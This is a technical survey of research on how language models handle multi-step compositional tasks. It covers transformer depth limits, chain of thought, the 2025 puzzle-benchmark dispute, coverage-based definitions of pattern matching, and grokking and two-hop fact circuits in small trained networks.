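*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) took voting much further. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. The system used a separate model call for each move, sampled until one answer led the others by a set margin, and completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

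Voting works here because no single move in the Tower of Hanoi is especially hard for the models. Pushkin and Abbé found that on the hard moves of Checkers Jumping, a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, so taking more votes doesn't correct it. Asking for the next eight moves instead of one often exposed the mistake. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. When asked for one move at a time, it failed with more than 11 pieces a side.

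### How much fits into one forward pass

A model that must answer immediately is limited by its fixed number of layers, even if it makes no mistakes. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass, given realistic limits on numerical precision. Such a circuit consists of simple gates that count their inputs, and it may grow wider for longer inputs but not deeper. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits cannot solve certain easy serial problems, such as tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

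Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou studied a shorter chain in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). For example, a prompt might list the mother of each of n people and the home town of each mother, then ask where Ann's mother lives. A single attention layer gathers all its information at once, so it can't first identify Ann's mother and then fetch her town, and it has too little capacity to fetch every town. They proved that the layer must sometimes be wrong once n log n exceeds H(d + 1)p, where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the vectors and p the number of bits per value. A second layer removes this difficulty, because the model can look up the mother in one layer and her town in the next. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu later showed that, for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers must become much wider as inputs grow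 if it is to compose L functions in a row.

None of this explains the failures of 2023. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can express all their tasks, and constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply. Weights that multiply numbers in one pass can therefore exist, but training may not produce them.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer get past the limit set by its depth. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer allowed to write polynomially many tokens in the length of its input can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma showed in the same year that T written steps are enough to simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. The model writes down the output of one gate, reads it back on the next pass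 and computes another. These too are existence proofs, and they don't show what a model learns.

If a model immediately gives the right answer to a problem that takes hundreds of steps by the usual procedure, anyone reading its internals can use the depth limit to rule out that it carried out those steps in order. It must have used a more parallel method or a shortcut.

A parallel method can be fully systematic. Pupils learn to add 555 and 446 from right to left, carrying as they go, but they could also work out the carry into the hundreds column directly. The units add up to 11, which produces a carry, and the tens add up to 9, which passes it on to the hundreds. The same test works for every column at once and for numbers of any length. In a network that adds this way, the carries would not appear one after another in successive layers.

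When a model writes out its reasoning, the internals of a single forward pass may not show how it reached the answer, because the text carries values from one pass to the next. If a model working on 7 × 49 has already written that the last digit is 3 and the digits before it are 34, the pass that produces 343 only has to join them. The internals of that pass could look like copying, although the model did the multiplication a few lines earlier.

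### Long multiplication with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to write long working before they answer, often with checks and fresh attempts. This can greatly improve arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much less, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

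Training a model to reason does not guarantee an improvement either. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* describes a small 2025 test in which each model attempted ten products of two five-digit numbers three times each, and o1 got all 30 answers right. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got four right, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, got 28.

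The best of these results are far better than those of 2023, but accuracy still falls as problems get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stay above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, and that every model tested fails at 15 digits. Without written steps, most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right, but even frontier models fail at five digits, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

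Letting a model run code can also greatly improve its accuracy. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) compares two frontier models with and without code execution on problems that require working through deep circuits. On the deepest circuits, accuracy was about 1% without code execution and 88% with it. A program executes every step exactly, so the model only has to write the program correctly.

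### The puzzle dispute of 2025

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had not overcome the limits that Dziri and colleagues described. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. Models without extended reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and all the models failed on large ones. Near the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well short of their output limit.

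Two other findings seemed especially damaging. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping did not help, although following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. The number of moves also predicted difficulty poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In that puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles in training.

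*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in the River Crossing test. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the test counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models had cut their Tower of Hanoi solutions short to avoid very long outputs. Several models wrote a correct program to print the moves for 15 disks when asked, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

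Lawsen traced the underlying argument about long outputs to Dziri and colleagues. If a model is 99.99% accurate per token, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error is only about 37%. Lawsen objected that such calculations ignore a model's ability to notice its limits and adapt. The objection is fair, but writing a program is a different task from carrying it out. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce it without being able to track disks through hundreds of moves.

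In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi cases. They pointed out that the models went wrong long before reaching their output limit, typically around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require. They also ruled out random sampling as the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose its most probable token. It did slightly better with sampling, solving 18% of the puzzles.

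An independent replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length could not matter. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It struggled when there were only four or five pairs but the boat held three.

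Familiarity is unlikely to explain that contrast, since puzzles with 100 pairs must be very rare in training data. With four seats, a simple rule works, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, a pair at a time. With three seats and five pairs, almost every sequence of crossings leads to a dead end. So the model could repeat an easy step many times, but it failed when it had to search for a sequence that avoided the dead ends.

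Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) also found in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that solution length matters less than how the steps interact. They trained small transformers to turn one grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating blocks. The largest model solved 80% of ordinary unseen problems but 55% of those designed so that moves partly cancelled or hid one another's effects. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in the training data.

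The Tower of Hanoi results are closer to what the error theory predicts, though not to its simplest form, which assumes a constant error rate. An error rate of 1% per move would give 73% accuracy at five disks and 8% at eight. The models were nearly perfect at five disks, and their accuracy then fell more steeply, which resembles the plateau and drop in Raju and Netrapalli's formula. The formula also fitted the results of their own version of the puzzle, which shuffled the disk labels and included the algorithm in the prompt. They think the models could apply the algorithm but lost track partway through. The million-move solution supports this view, since splitting the work into single moves would not have made a model reliable if it could not apply the rules.

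### Proofs of open problems and mistakes on easy questions

By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. It also cites a reported formalization, in the proof-checking program Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

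A single invalid step ruins a proof, so long proofs should be nearly impossible under the assumptions of 2023. One of those assumptions, that a model can't recover from its errors, no longer holds when a proof checker is used. Lean rejects any invalid step, and the model can try again until its budget runs out, so errors make the search longer but don't make the final proof wrong. The proofs also show that models can produce long solutions that nobody had written before. They don't show that a model works the same way on everyday problems, and one success after many attempts shows a model's best performance rather than its usual performance.

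Kelly and colleagues at Google measured the usual case with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. If errors were independent across the 16 answers, that average would have been about 60%, so the errors cluster on particular questions, much like the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. When a model failed a family, it usually failed on just one variant and solved the other three every time, which would be odd if it applied one rule to all four.

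These figures are weaker evidence about compositional tasks than they seem. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers, while models almost always solved the logical deduction problems. The test also includes only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the models would be more reliable on a random sample of easy questions. Among people, 91% of individual answers were correct.

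Written reasoning made a large difference on the questions closest to those in the 2023 study. In the mathematics and step-by-step procedures category, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of families at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. On vision questions, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

Some of the remaining mistakes do look like pattern matching. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered riddles. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5%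 of the originals.

The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This is more direct evidence of reuse than the fragment counts of 2023, because the same memory that helped with the original riddle hurt with the altered one. But none of the nine models used extended reasoning, and all had to explain their answer in one sentence. Even so, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised most of the altered riddles.

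Models that reason at length still make this mistake, though much less often. Kelly and colleagues found that 8% of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. A stranger failure appeared mainly in the smallest models, which sometimes made errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such errors, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

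## Networks trained on artificial tasks: pattern matching defined and measured

The 2023 study defined "matching" loosely, and its tasks have so many regularities that a right answer could have several explanations. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) defined the term exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They then trained small networks from scratch on tasks with little to learn except which input fragments are interchangeable.

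### Tasks built from random tables

An input to their simplest task, two-hop, is a row of three symbols from a set of, for example, 50. A table f₁ converts the first two symbols into an intermediate value b, and a table f₂ converts b and the third symbol into the answer t:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The network is given inputs and answers but never b. The researchers fill in both tables at random, so knowing some of the 2,500 entries in a table doesn't help predict the others. In multiplication, by contrast, someone who knows that 7 × 49 equals 49 × 7, and likewise for every other pair, has only about half as many products to learn. Someone who knows that the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product can get part of any product right. The only regularity left in the random tables is that many pairs of symbols lead to the same b, which makes those pairs interchangeable.

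Two larger tasks add a third table. In the three-hop task, the third table combines the two-hop result with a fourth symbol. In the parallel two-hop task, one table maps x₁ and x₂ to an intermediate value, another maps x₃ and x₄ to a second intermediate value, and the third table combines the two.

### Interchangeable fragments and coverage

A learner can discover that two fragments are interchangeable by seeing them in the same contexts, where a context is the rest of the input. Two fragments in the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and the answers agree in every context they share. Suppose the training data consist of six examples:

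| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| A B K | 3 |
| C D K | 3 |
| A B L | 7 |
| C D L | 7 |
| A B M | 1 |
| E F N | 4 |

Suppose also that AB, CD and EF all lead to the same b, though the learner does not know this. AB and CD share two contexts, K and L, and the answers agree in both, so the two pairs are 2-equivalent. Replacing AB with CD in the training input ABM gives CDM, an unseen input whose answer the learner can predict to be 1. The answer to EFM is also 1, but EF appears only with N, and no other pair appears with N, so nothing in the data connects EF to AB or CD.

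Adding the example CDN → 4 would give EF and CD a shared context, so the learner could then get from EFM to CDM and from there to ABM.

Chang and colleagues describe such chains with a substitution graph. It has a node for every possible input and a link between any two inputs that differ by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a training set is the training inputs plus every input connected to them by a chain of links. CDM is in the 2-coverage of the six examples, and EFM is outside coverage altogether. With the extra example, EFM enters the 1-coverage but not the 2-coverage, because EF and CD share only one context. On this definition, pattern matching is generalization that relies on such swaps, so it cannot extend beyond coverage.

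EFM was in-distribution from the start by the usual standard, because the training data already used both table entries it needs, f₁(E, F) in EFN and f₂(b, M) in ABM. Coverage is a stricter condition, and researchers can compute it before training, which makes the hypothesis easier to refute than it was when the evidence was a count of exact copies in the training data.

The number k matters because one agreement may be a coincidence. With 50 symbols, two pairs that lead to different values of b have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same answer in any one context.

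### Accuracy and the amount of evidence

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with eight layers and 96 million parameters. The researchers withheld 30% of the entries in each table, which left about 61,000 possible two-hop inputs, and trained the network on 10,000 of them. They tested it on new combinations of entries that appeared in training and, as a control, on inputs that needed at least one entry that did not.

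A training set of 5,000 examples would have brought every new combination into the 1-coverage, so a learner that could generalize from a single shared context would have got them all right. The network needed more than one. Its accuracy on an input rose with the highest k at which that input was covered, and inputs with a low k improved late in a run of 50,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models do badly on rare combinations of familiar things, since such combinations share few contexts with anything else.

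On the control inputs, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2% however long training lasted. This tells us little about the network, because the missing entry was random and even someone who knew the exact structure of the task could only have guessed it. The evidence for pattern matching is the rise in accuracy with k, but part of that rise may have a simpler cause, since fragments that share many contexts also tend to appear in more training examples.

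The network's activations also varied with k. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They took the average similarity between activations for inputs with the same b and subtracted the average for inputs with different values of b. This gap peaked at 0.28 for inputs with k below 3, 0.43 for k = 3 and 0.50 for k above 3. It was zero for the control inputs. Activations clustered by b most clearly in the early layers at the position of the second symbol, where the network first has both of the symbols that determine b.

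The researchers tested whether the clusters affect the output by patching in activations from a run with a different b. Activations from the same early layers moved the output strongly towards that run's answer. Together with the clustering, this is good evidence that the network uses b. The patching result alone would not show this, because a copied activation could also carry the identities of the two symbols.

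A network that converts each pair into a common state for b, and uses that state to find the answer, is in effect computing f₁ and then f₂, so pattern matching in this sense is compatible with computing the intermediate steps. The definition limits which inputs a solution can extend to. Within coverage, a pattern matcher and a network that has learned both tables could behave identically.

### A state that the logit lens misses

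A researcher using the logit lens on this network would not have found b. The token for b stayed far down the lens's ranking throughout training, although the network solved the task. Training never required the network to output b, so it did not push the network to represent b in a form that the final layer would convert into that token.

Chang and colleagues then trained a network with the same table for both steps and added 2,500 examples of the first step alone, in which the answer was b. In this network the lens gave the right token from layer 3 onwards. The researchers changed two things at once, but the added examples are the more likely reason, because those examples tied b to a token.

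The training data of language models often includes such examples. Training on many sentences that place Dallas in Texas gives a model practice in producing "Texas" after "Dallas", so the lens is more likely to detect "Texas". Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on individual facts about invented people and on questions that chain up to four facts. Using linear probes, they decoded the intermediate people from successive layers, in the order of the steps.

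### How much data coverage requires

How many training examples does it take to cover every new combination? For the two-hop task with n symbols, a rough calculation gives the answer:

1. With N training examples out of n³ possible inputs, any given input is in the training data with probability p = N/n³.
2. Two pairs both appear with a given third symbol with probability p². There are n third symbols, so the pairs share np² contexts on average.
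3. When that average is small, the probability that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)ᵏ, ignoring constants.
4. About n pairs lead to each value of b, so a pair has roughly n(np²)ᵏ equivalents that the data reveal. To avoid leaving pairs isolated, this number must be at least about 1.
5. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives N ≳ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The full proof adds logarithmic factors and shows that, once no pair is isolated, the pairs for each b almost certainly form a single connected group. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of 2 or more, Chang and colleagues also proved that, on some two-hop tasks, a learner confined to k-coverage will almost certainly fail with less data than this. Any learner needs on the order of n² examples just to see all the table entries. The exponent rises above 2 because the learner needs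 more examples to establish which pairs are interchangeable.

To compare this with real networks, the researchers varied the number of symbols, n, from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set that gave over 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 epochs of reaching 99% on the training data. The required data grew as a power of n, with an exponent of 2.26 for the two-hop task, 2.43 for parallel two-hop and 2.58 for three-hop. Doubling the number of symbols in the two-hop task therefore requires 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

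A breakdown by model size shows no consistent benefit from extra parameters:

| Parameters | Two-hop | Parallel two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The two-hop exponent was 2.00 for Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of its input instead of using attention, though the researchers could measure it only up to 100 symbols.

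Chang and colleagues' claim that the exponents are invariant is a little too strong. The parallel exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the models grew, and for the last two tasks the figures for the 96-million-parameter model differ by 0.08 from those in the main results. The researchers also measured each required size only to within about 25%, which could shift an exponent by up to 0.2 over a fourfold range of n.

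The agreement with the theory is also a loose test. The theorem covers only the two-hop task and allows any exponent from 2 up to 2.5, depending on how much evidence a network needs, which nobody knows in advance. The data do support the more modest conclusion that making a network 20 times larger did not let it learn these tasks from much less data.

Yao and colleagues found that the number of training questions needed rose even more steeply for longer chains. In their larger data set, with 500 people and 20 relations such as "instructor", the model needed ten times as many questions to learn three-step chains as two-step ones, and a hundred times as many for four-step chains. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-step chains from the same number of questions it had needed for two-step ones. The increase therefore came mainly from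 the number of possible combinations, not the length of the chain. Chang and colleagues offer their scaling law as an explanation, and it predicts growth of this general kind.

### When one input affects the answer by two routes

In the remaining task, the second symbol enters both tables:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

If AB and CD lead to the same b, they are interchangeable in the two-hop task. Here, f₂ also receives B in one case and D in the other, so ABK and CDK can have different answers. AB is interchangeable only with pairs that lead to the same b and end in B, such as GB. The data therefore support treating AB and GB alike, but not AB and CD. Chang and colleagues predicted that the network would form separate internal states for "b with B" and "b with D", and they named the problem path ambiguity.

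Long multiplication has a similar structure. Both 7 × 9 and 8 × 8 produce a carry of 6, but replacing the first with the second in 7 × 49 changes more than the last digit, because the 7 also multiplies the 4. 7 × 49 is 343 and 8 × 48 is 384, so the digits before the last change from 34 to 38 even though the carry is the same.

Path ambiguity reduces the number of pairs that can replace one another. In the two-hop task with 50 symbols, about 35 of the pairs available for training lead to each b, and any of them can replace any other. With path ambiguity, the second symbol must match as well, so a pair has fewer than one possible replacement on average.

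GPT-2 went from failure to complete success on the two-hop task at around 20,000 examples. On the task with two routes, it still failed under the same training schedule with 50,000 of the 61,000 possible inputs. Neither a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba did much better.

GPT-2 took 36,000 epochs to reach 96% accuracy on new combinations. The researchers then looked for b in its activations. When they grouped inputs by b, the largest cosine gap was 0.01, so they found no sign of a common state. When they grouped inputs by both b and the second symbol, the largest gap was 0.18, which is well below the two-hop network's 0.50 but fits the prediction. Patching also showed that the answer depended strongly on activations at both the first and second symbols' positions, whereas in the two-hop network the effect was concentrated where the clusters were.

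This network had not memorised its answers, since it was 96% accurate on inputs it had never seen, but someone who searched it for b might conclude that it had. Chang and colleagues warn that linear probes and the logit lens could miss intermediate values in such networks. Their evidence is the cosine gap, but a trained probe might still recover b when the gap is near zero, because a few directions in the activations can carry the value even when overall similarity is low.

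The network may also not have missed anything. Because f₂ is random, nothing in the answers relates "b with B" to "b with D". One could rename the intermediate values separately for each second symbol, rearrange f₂ to match, and get the same answers to every question. The common b comes from how the researchers generated the data, and no learner could recover it from the answers alone. In arithmetic, by contrast, a carry of 6 adds 6 whatever the multiplier is, so a network could gain from using one representation of the carry everywhere. This experiment cannot show whether a network would do so.

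### What written steps repair

Chang and colleagues also trained networks to write each intermediate value before the answer. In the two-hop task, a network given x₁, x₂ and x₃ output b and then t. The three-hop exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the two-hop exponent from 2.26 to 2.09. Even a five-hop task had an exponent of only 1.80. The researchers argue that writing the intermediate values turns a long chain into a series of single lookups, so extra steps no longer multiply the number of combinations the network must see.

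Writing b also improved accuracy on the task with two routes, but the network still fell short of the perfect score it achieved on two-hop. The researchers suspect that it still had too little evidence that it should treat pairs leading to the same b alike in the second step. This is plausible because, although x₁ is irrelevant once b is written, few training examples share b, x₂ and x₃ but differ in x₁. A network that keeps using x₁ is therefore seldom wrong during training.

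Their evidence from the activations is weaker. At the position of the written b, activations clustered more tightly by b and x₂ together than by b alone, which they interpret as the network failing to separate the two. But the second step needs x₂ again, so a network that solved the task perfectly would probably bring x₂ to that position too.

### What random tables leave out

Natural tasks offer ways to generalize that random tables are designed to exclude. Chang and colleagues describe two. A learner may discover a property of an operation that holds for all inputs, such as that the order of two numbers does not affect their product, or that some part of the input never affects the output. It may also reuse an operation at a different step. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is the second step of the Dallas question, but the first step in finding the river that runs through the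 capital of Texas. A network that stored the fact once and used it at both steps could answer questions outside its coverage.

The scaling law and the coverage boundary therefore apply to learners that rely only on swaps. A language model that succeeds outside coverage must be using something besides swaps. If it fails there, pattern matching is one possible explanation. The researchers suggest that pattern matching might explain some planning failures and the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions about B. They did not test either case, and their experiments used only fixed-length inputs.

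Changing the training data can also remove the obstacle. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a GPT-2-like model generalized completely out of distribution on two-step questions once its training data also presented each fact in the format the second step needs. With the original data, its accuracy stayed near zero.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether networks can reuse an operation. They gave small transformers a string of six letters and a list of functions to apply in order, then tested them on lists absent from the training data. When the functions were random one-to-one letter substitutions, networks trained only on final answers got 0% right at every list length from two to six. Networks trained to write out the intermediate strings were almost perfect on lists the same length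 as those in training.

Many of these problems were solvable, unlike the control inputs in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the list "X then Y" is missing but the training data include "X then Z", "W then Z" and "W then Y". If applying X to one letter and W to another gives the same result after Z, then X and W must have produced the same letter, because Z is one-to-one. Y will therefore also give the same result for both. This swaps equivalent fragments, so coverage can include such a problem, but the network can still fail it. However, the networks trained for only 100 to 200 epochs, and more training might have helped.

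Networks trained on final answers often did well with ordinary string functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Their success depended on whether a new list of functions had the same overall effect as one in the training data. For example, "sort, then keep the vowels" has the same effect as "keep the vowels, then sort". Accuracy was close to zero when no test list had such a counterpart, and between 70% and 80% when all of them did.

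Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, to predict the output of short programs. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning data included other programs that compute the same function, and only minimally otherwise. The researchers do not claim that this equivalence was the only cause, since real programs also differ in length, structure and the libraries they use.

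## Networks trained on two-hop facts: a real circuit that does not generalize

Chang and colleagues pointed out that a network could answer questions beyond its coverage if it stored each fact once and used it at either step. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn to do this from invented facts. The networks learned to answer two-step questions in two steps, and the researchers located each step in the network. But the networks failed completely on questions that combined facts they had seen only individually.

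### Composed and isolated facts

The data describe a random world of 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation. Each entity has 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts of the form "Texas, capital, Austin". A two-hop question gives an entity and two relations, such as "Dallas, state, capital", and the network has to answer in a single forward pass.

The training data include all 40,000 facts as single statements. The researchers picked 5% of them at random (the 2,000 isolated facts) and built the two-hop training questions only from the other 38,000 (the composed facts).

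The in-distribution test questions pair two composed facts that were not paired in training, and the out-of-distribution questions pair two isolated facts. Anyone who had memorised the facts and understood the rule could answer both kinds, whereas Chang and colleagues' control inputs required table entries that nobody could have known.

Other researchers use "out-of-distribution" for easier tests. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for new pairings of facts, and a single-layer network passed that test. The paper's default data set also has 90 links between ten entities, with labels drawn from 10,000 relations. Almost every relation occurs only once, so the second relation in a question is nearly enough to identify the answer, and the network can skip the first step.

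### Generalizing long after fitting the training data

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on the facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for each composed fact. After about 14,000 training steps, its accuracy was over 99% on the training data but had never exceeded 9.2% on the new in-distribution questions. After roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on those questions was close to 100%. On pairs of isolated facts, it was still zero after 2 million steps.

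This is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first described in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. Wang and colleagues explain it by how much the network has to store. To memorise every answer, it must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers. To look up one fact and then the other, it must store the 40,000 facts and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn. Training then slowly moves it to the solution that stores less, helped by weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights.

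Two of their results support this account. The network generalized sooner with stronger weight decay, and also with more questions per fact, which gave it more to memorise for each fact. Adding entities while keeping the number of questions per fact constant made no such difference. With 18 questions per fact, the network got 96.7% of new in-distribution questions right before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay is not essential to learning the two-step method.

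### The two lookups

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to look for the trained network's circuit, the part that computes the answer. To apply patching to "Dallas, state, capital", for example, they would replace "state" with a relation that leads to a different answer, copy a single activation from that run into the original one, and see whether the original answer changed.

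After grokking, the most important activations were in layer 5. The lens gave the bridge entity, Texas, at the position of the first relation and "capital" at the position of the second. Changing the entity or the first relation had no effect on the layer-5 activation at the second relation, so Texas and "capital" were still separate in that layer. The layers above combined them and retrieved Austin.

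The lens also gave Texas *before* grokking, when the network was still answering mostly from memory. Replacing the activation at that position with a different one had little effect on the answer then, but a large effect after grokking. A researcher using only the lens would have found the bridge entity in both networks and could have wrongly concluded that both used it.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, 2025) measured the same thing in a similar experiment. During the memorization phase, the lens already recovered the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases that started from a composed fact.

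Ye and colleagues also used a stricter patching test, copying the activation thought to represent the bridge entity into an unrelated question and checking for one particular answer. Wang and colleagues had counted any change of answer, which shows that an activation matters but not what it represents. Suppose an activation represents Texas and the network uses it as such. Copying it into "Lyon, country, largest city" should then change the answer from Paris to Houston, which answers neither original question. Such patches worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. They hardly ever worked during memorization, so stored answers don't explain their success.

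Together, these results are strong evidence that the network answers questions about composed facts by looking up the bridge entity and then using it to look up the answer.

### Why isolated facts fail

The second lookup takes place above layer 5, so the second fact must be stored there. Training on "Dallas, state, capital" encourages the network to store the capital of Texas in its upper layers. If that fact appears in training only as the question "Texas, capital", the network can retrieve the answer in its lower layers, and training does not encourage it to store a second copy higher up. On the out-of-distribution questions, Wang and colleagues found the right bridge entity and the right second relation in layer 5. The first lookup had worked, but the upper layers did not contain the fact needed for the second.

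If this is right, an isolated fact should cause trouble only as the second step. Wang and colleagues tested only questions in which both facts were isolated. Ye and colleagues tested the cases separately and found that networks eventually learned to answer when the first fact was isolated and the second composed, but never when the first was composed and the second isolated. They also removed some facts from the second step of all training questions while still using them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, but its other answers were unaffected.

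Ye and colleagues nevertheless call the success with isolated first facts illusory. A transformer of this kind reads left to right, so its activation at "state" is the same whether the input ends there or continues with "capital". Learning the single fact therefore also teaches the network the first step of the question. "Illusory" seems too strong, since the network reaches the right answer through the right bridge entity. But the success is fragile, because it appeared when 80% of the facts were composed and disappeared when half were.

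Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that for a single fact, the answer is already present by layer 5, and a linear transformation almost exactly reproduces what the later layers do to it. Blocking attention to earlier positions in layers 6 to 8 made little difference on single facts but cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, because the upper layers could no longer retrieve the bridge entity.

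The researchers then fed the isolated facts directly into layer 6, in the form the network uses for entities and relations at that depth, and trained only the layers above on them. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially, although the network still had not seen any two-hop questions about those facts. This is the most direct support for the explanation, because accuracy improved when the researchers added the lookup they thought was missing.

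Tracing this network on ordinary questions would reveal a two-step computation, and patching would confirm that the network used it to answer. But it would be wrong to infer that the network can combine any two facts it knows. Wang and colleagues derived their circuit from 300 *training* questions, and it does not show which facts the upper layers lack. Someone who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the network never combines facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result explains the pattern matching that Dziri and colleagues reported. It does explain why success depends so heavily on the training questions, but on the questions it got right, the network was combining facts rather than assembling stored answers.

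### Comparing two entities

A comparison also requires two facts. In Wang and colleagues' version, the network learns values such as the ages of 1,000 entities and must classify one entity as younger than, older than or the same age as another. They again left some facts, here 10%, out of the training comparisons. The network generalized late, as before, but this time it also succeeded with these isolated facts.

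Comparing two ages is different because neither lookup depends on the other's result. The network retrieves both ages in its lower layers, each at the position of its own entity, and compares them in the upper layers. It needs only one copy of each fact, stored in the same layers where it would retrieve an isolated fact. The same architecture thus learned a systematic solution for comparison but not for two-hop composition.

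In a harder version, the training data omitted the ages of some entities and included only a sample of comparisons between them and entities of known age. The network still correctly compared two entities with omitted ages 99.3% of the time, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. It also gave most of the omitted ages correctly when prompted for them directly.

### Using the same layers twice

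If the upper layers fail because they lack facts stored lower down, sharing weights between the two sets of layers could help. Wang and colleagues gave the first four layers and the last four the same weights, so that the network runs through one block twice. The network then began to answer two-hop questions about facts it had seen only in isolation, though much later in training than questions about facts it had seen composed.

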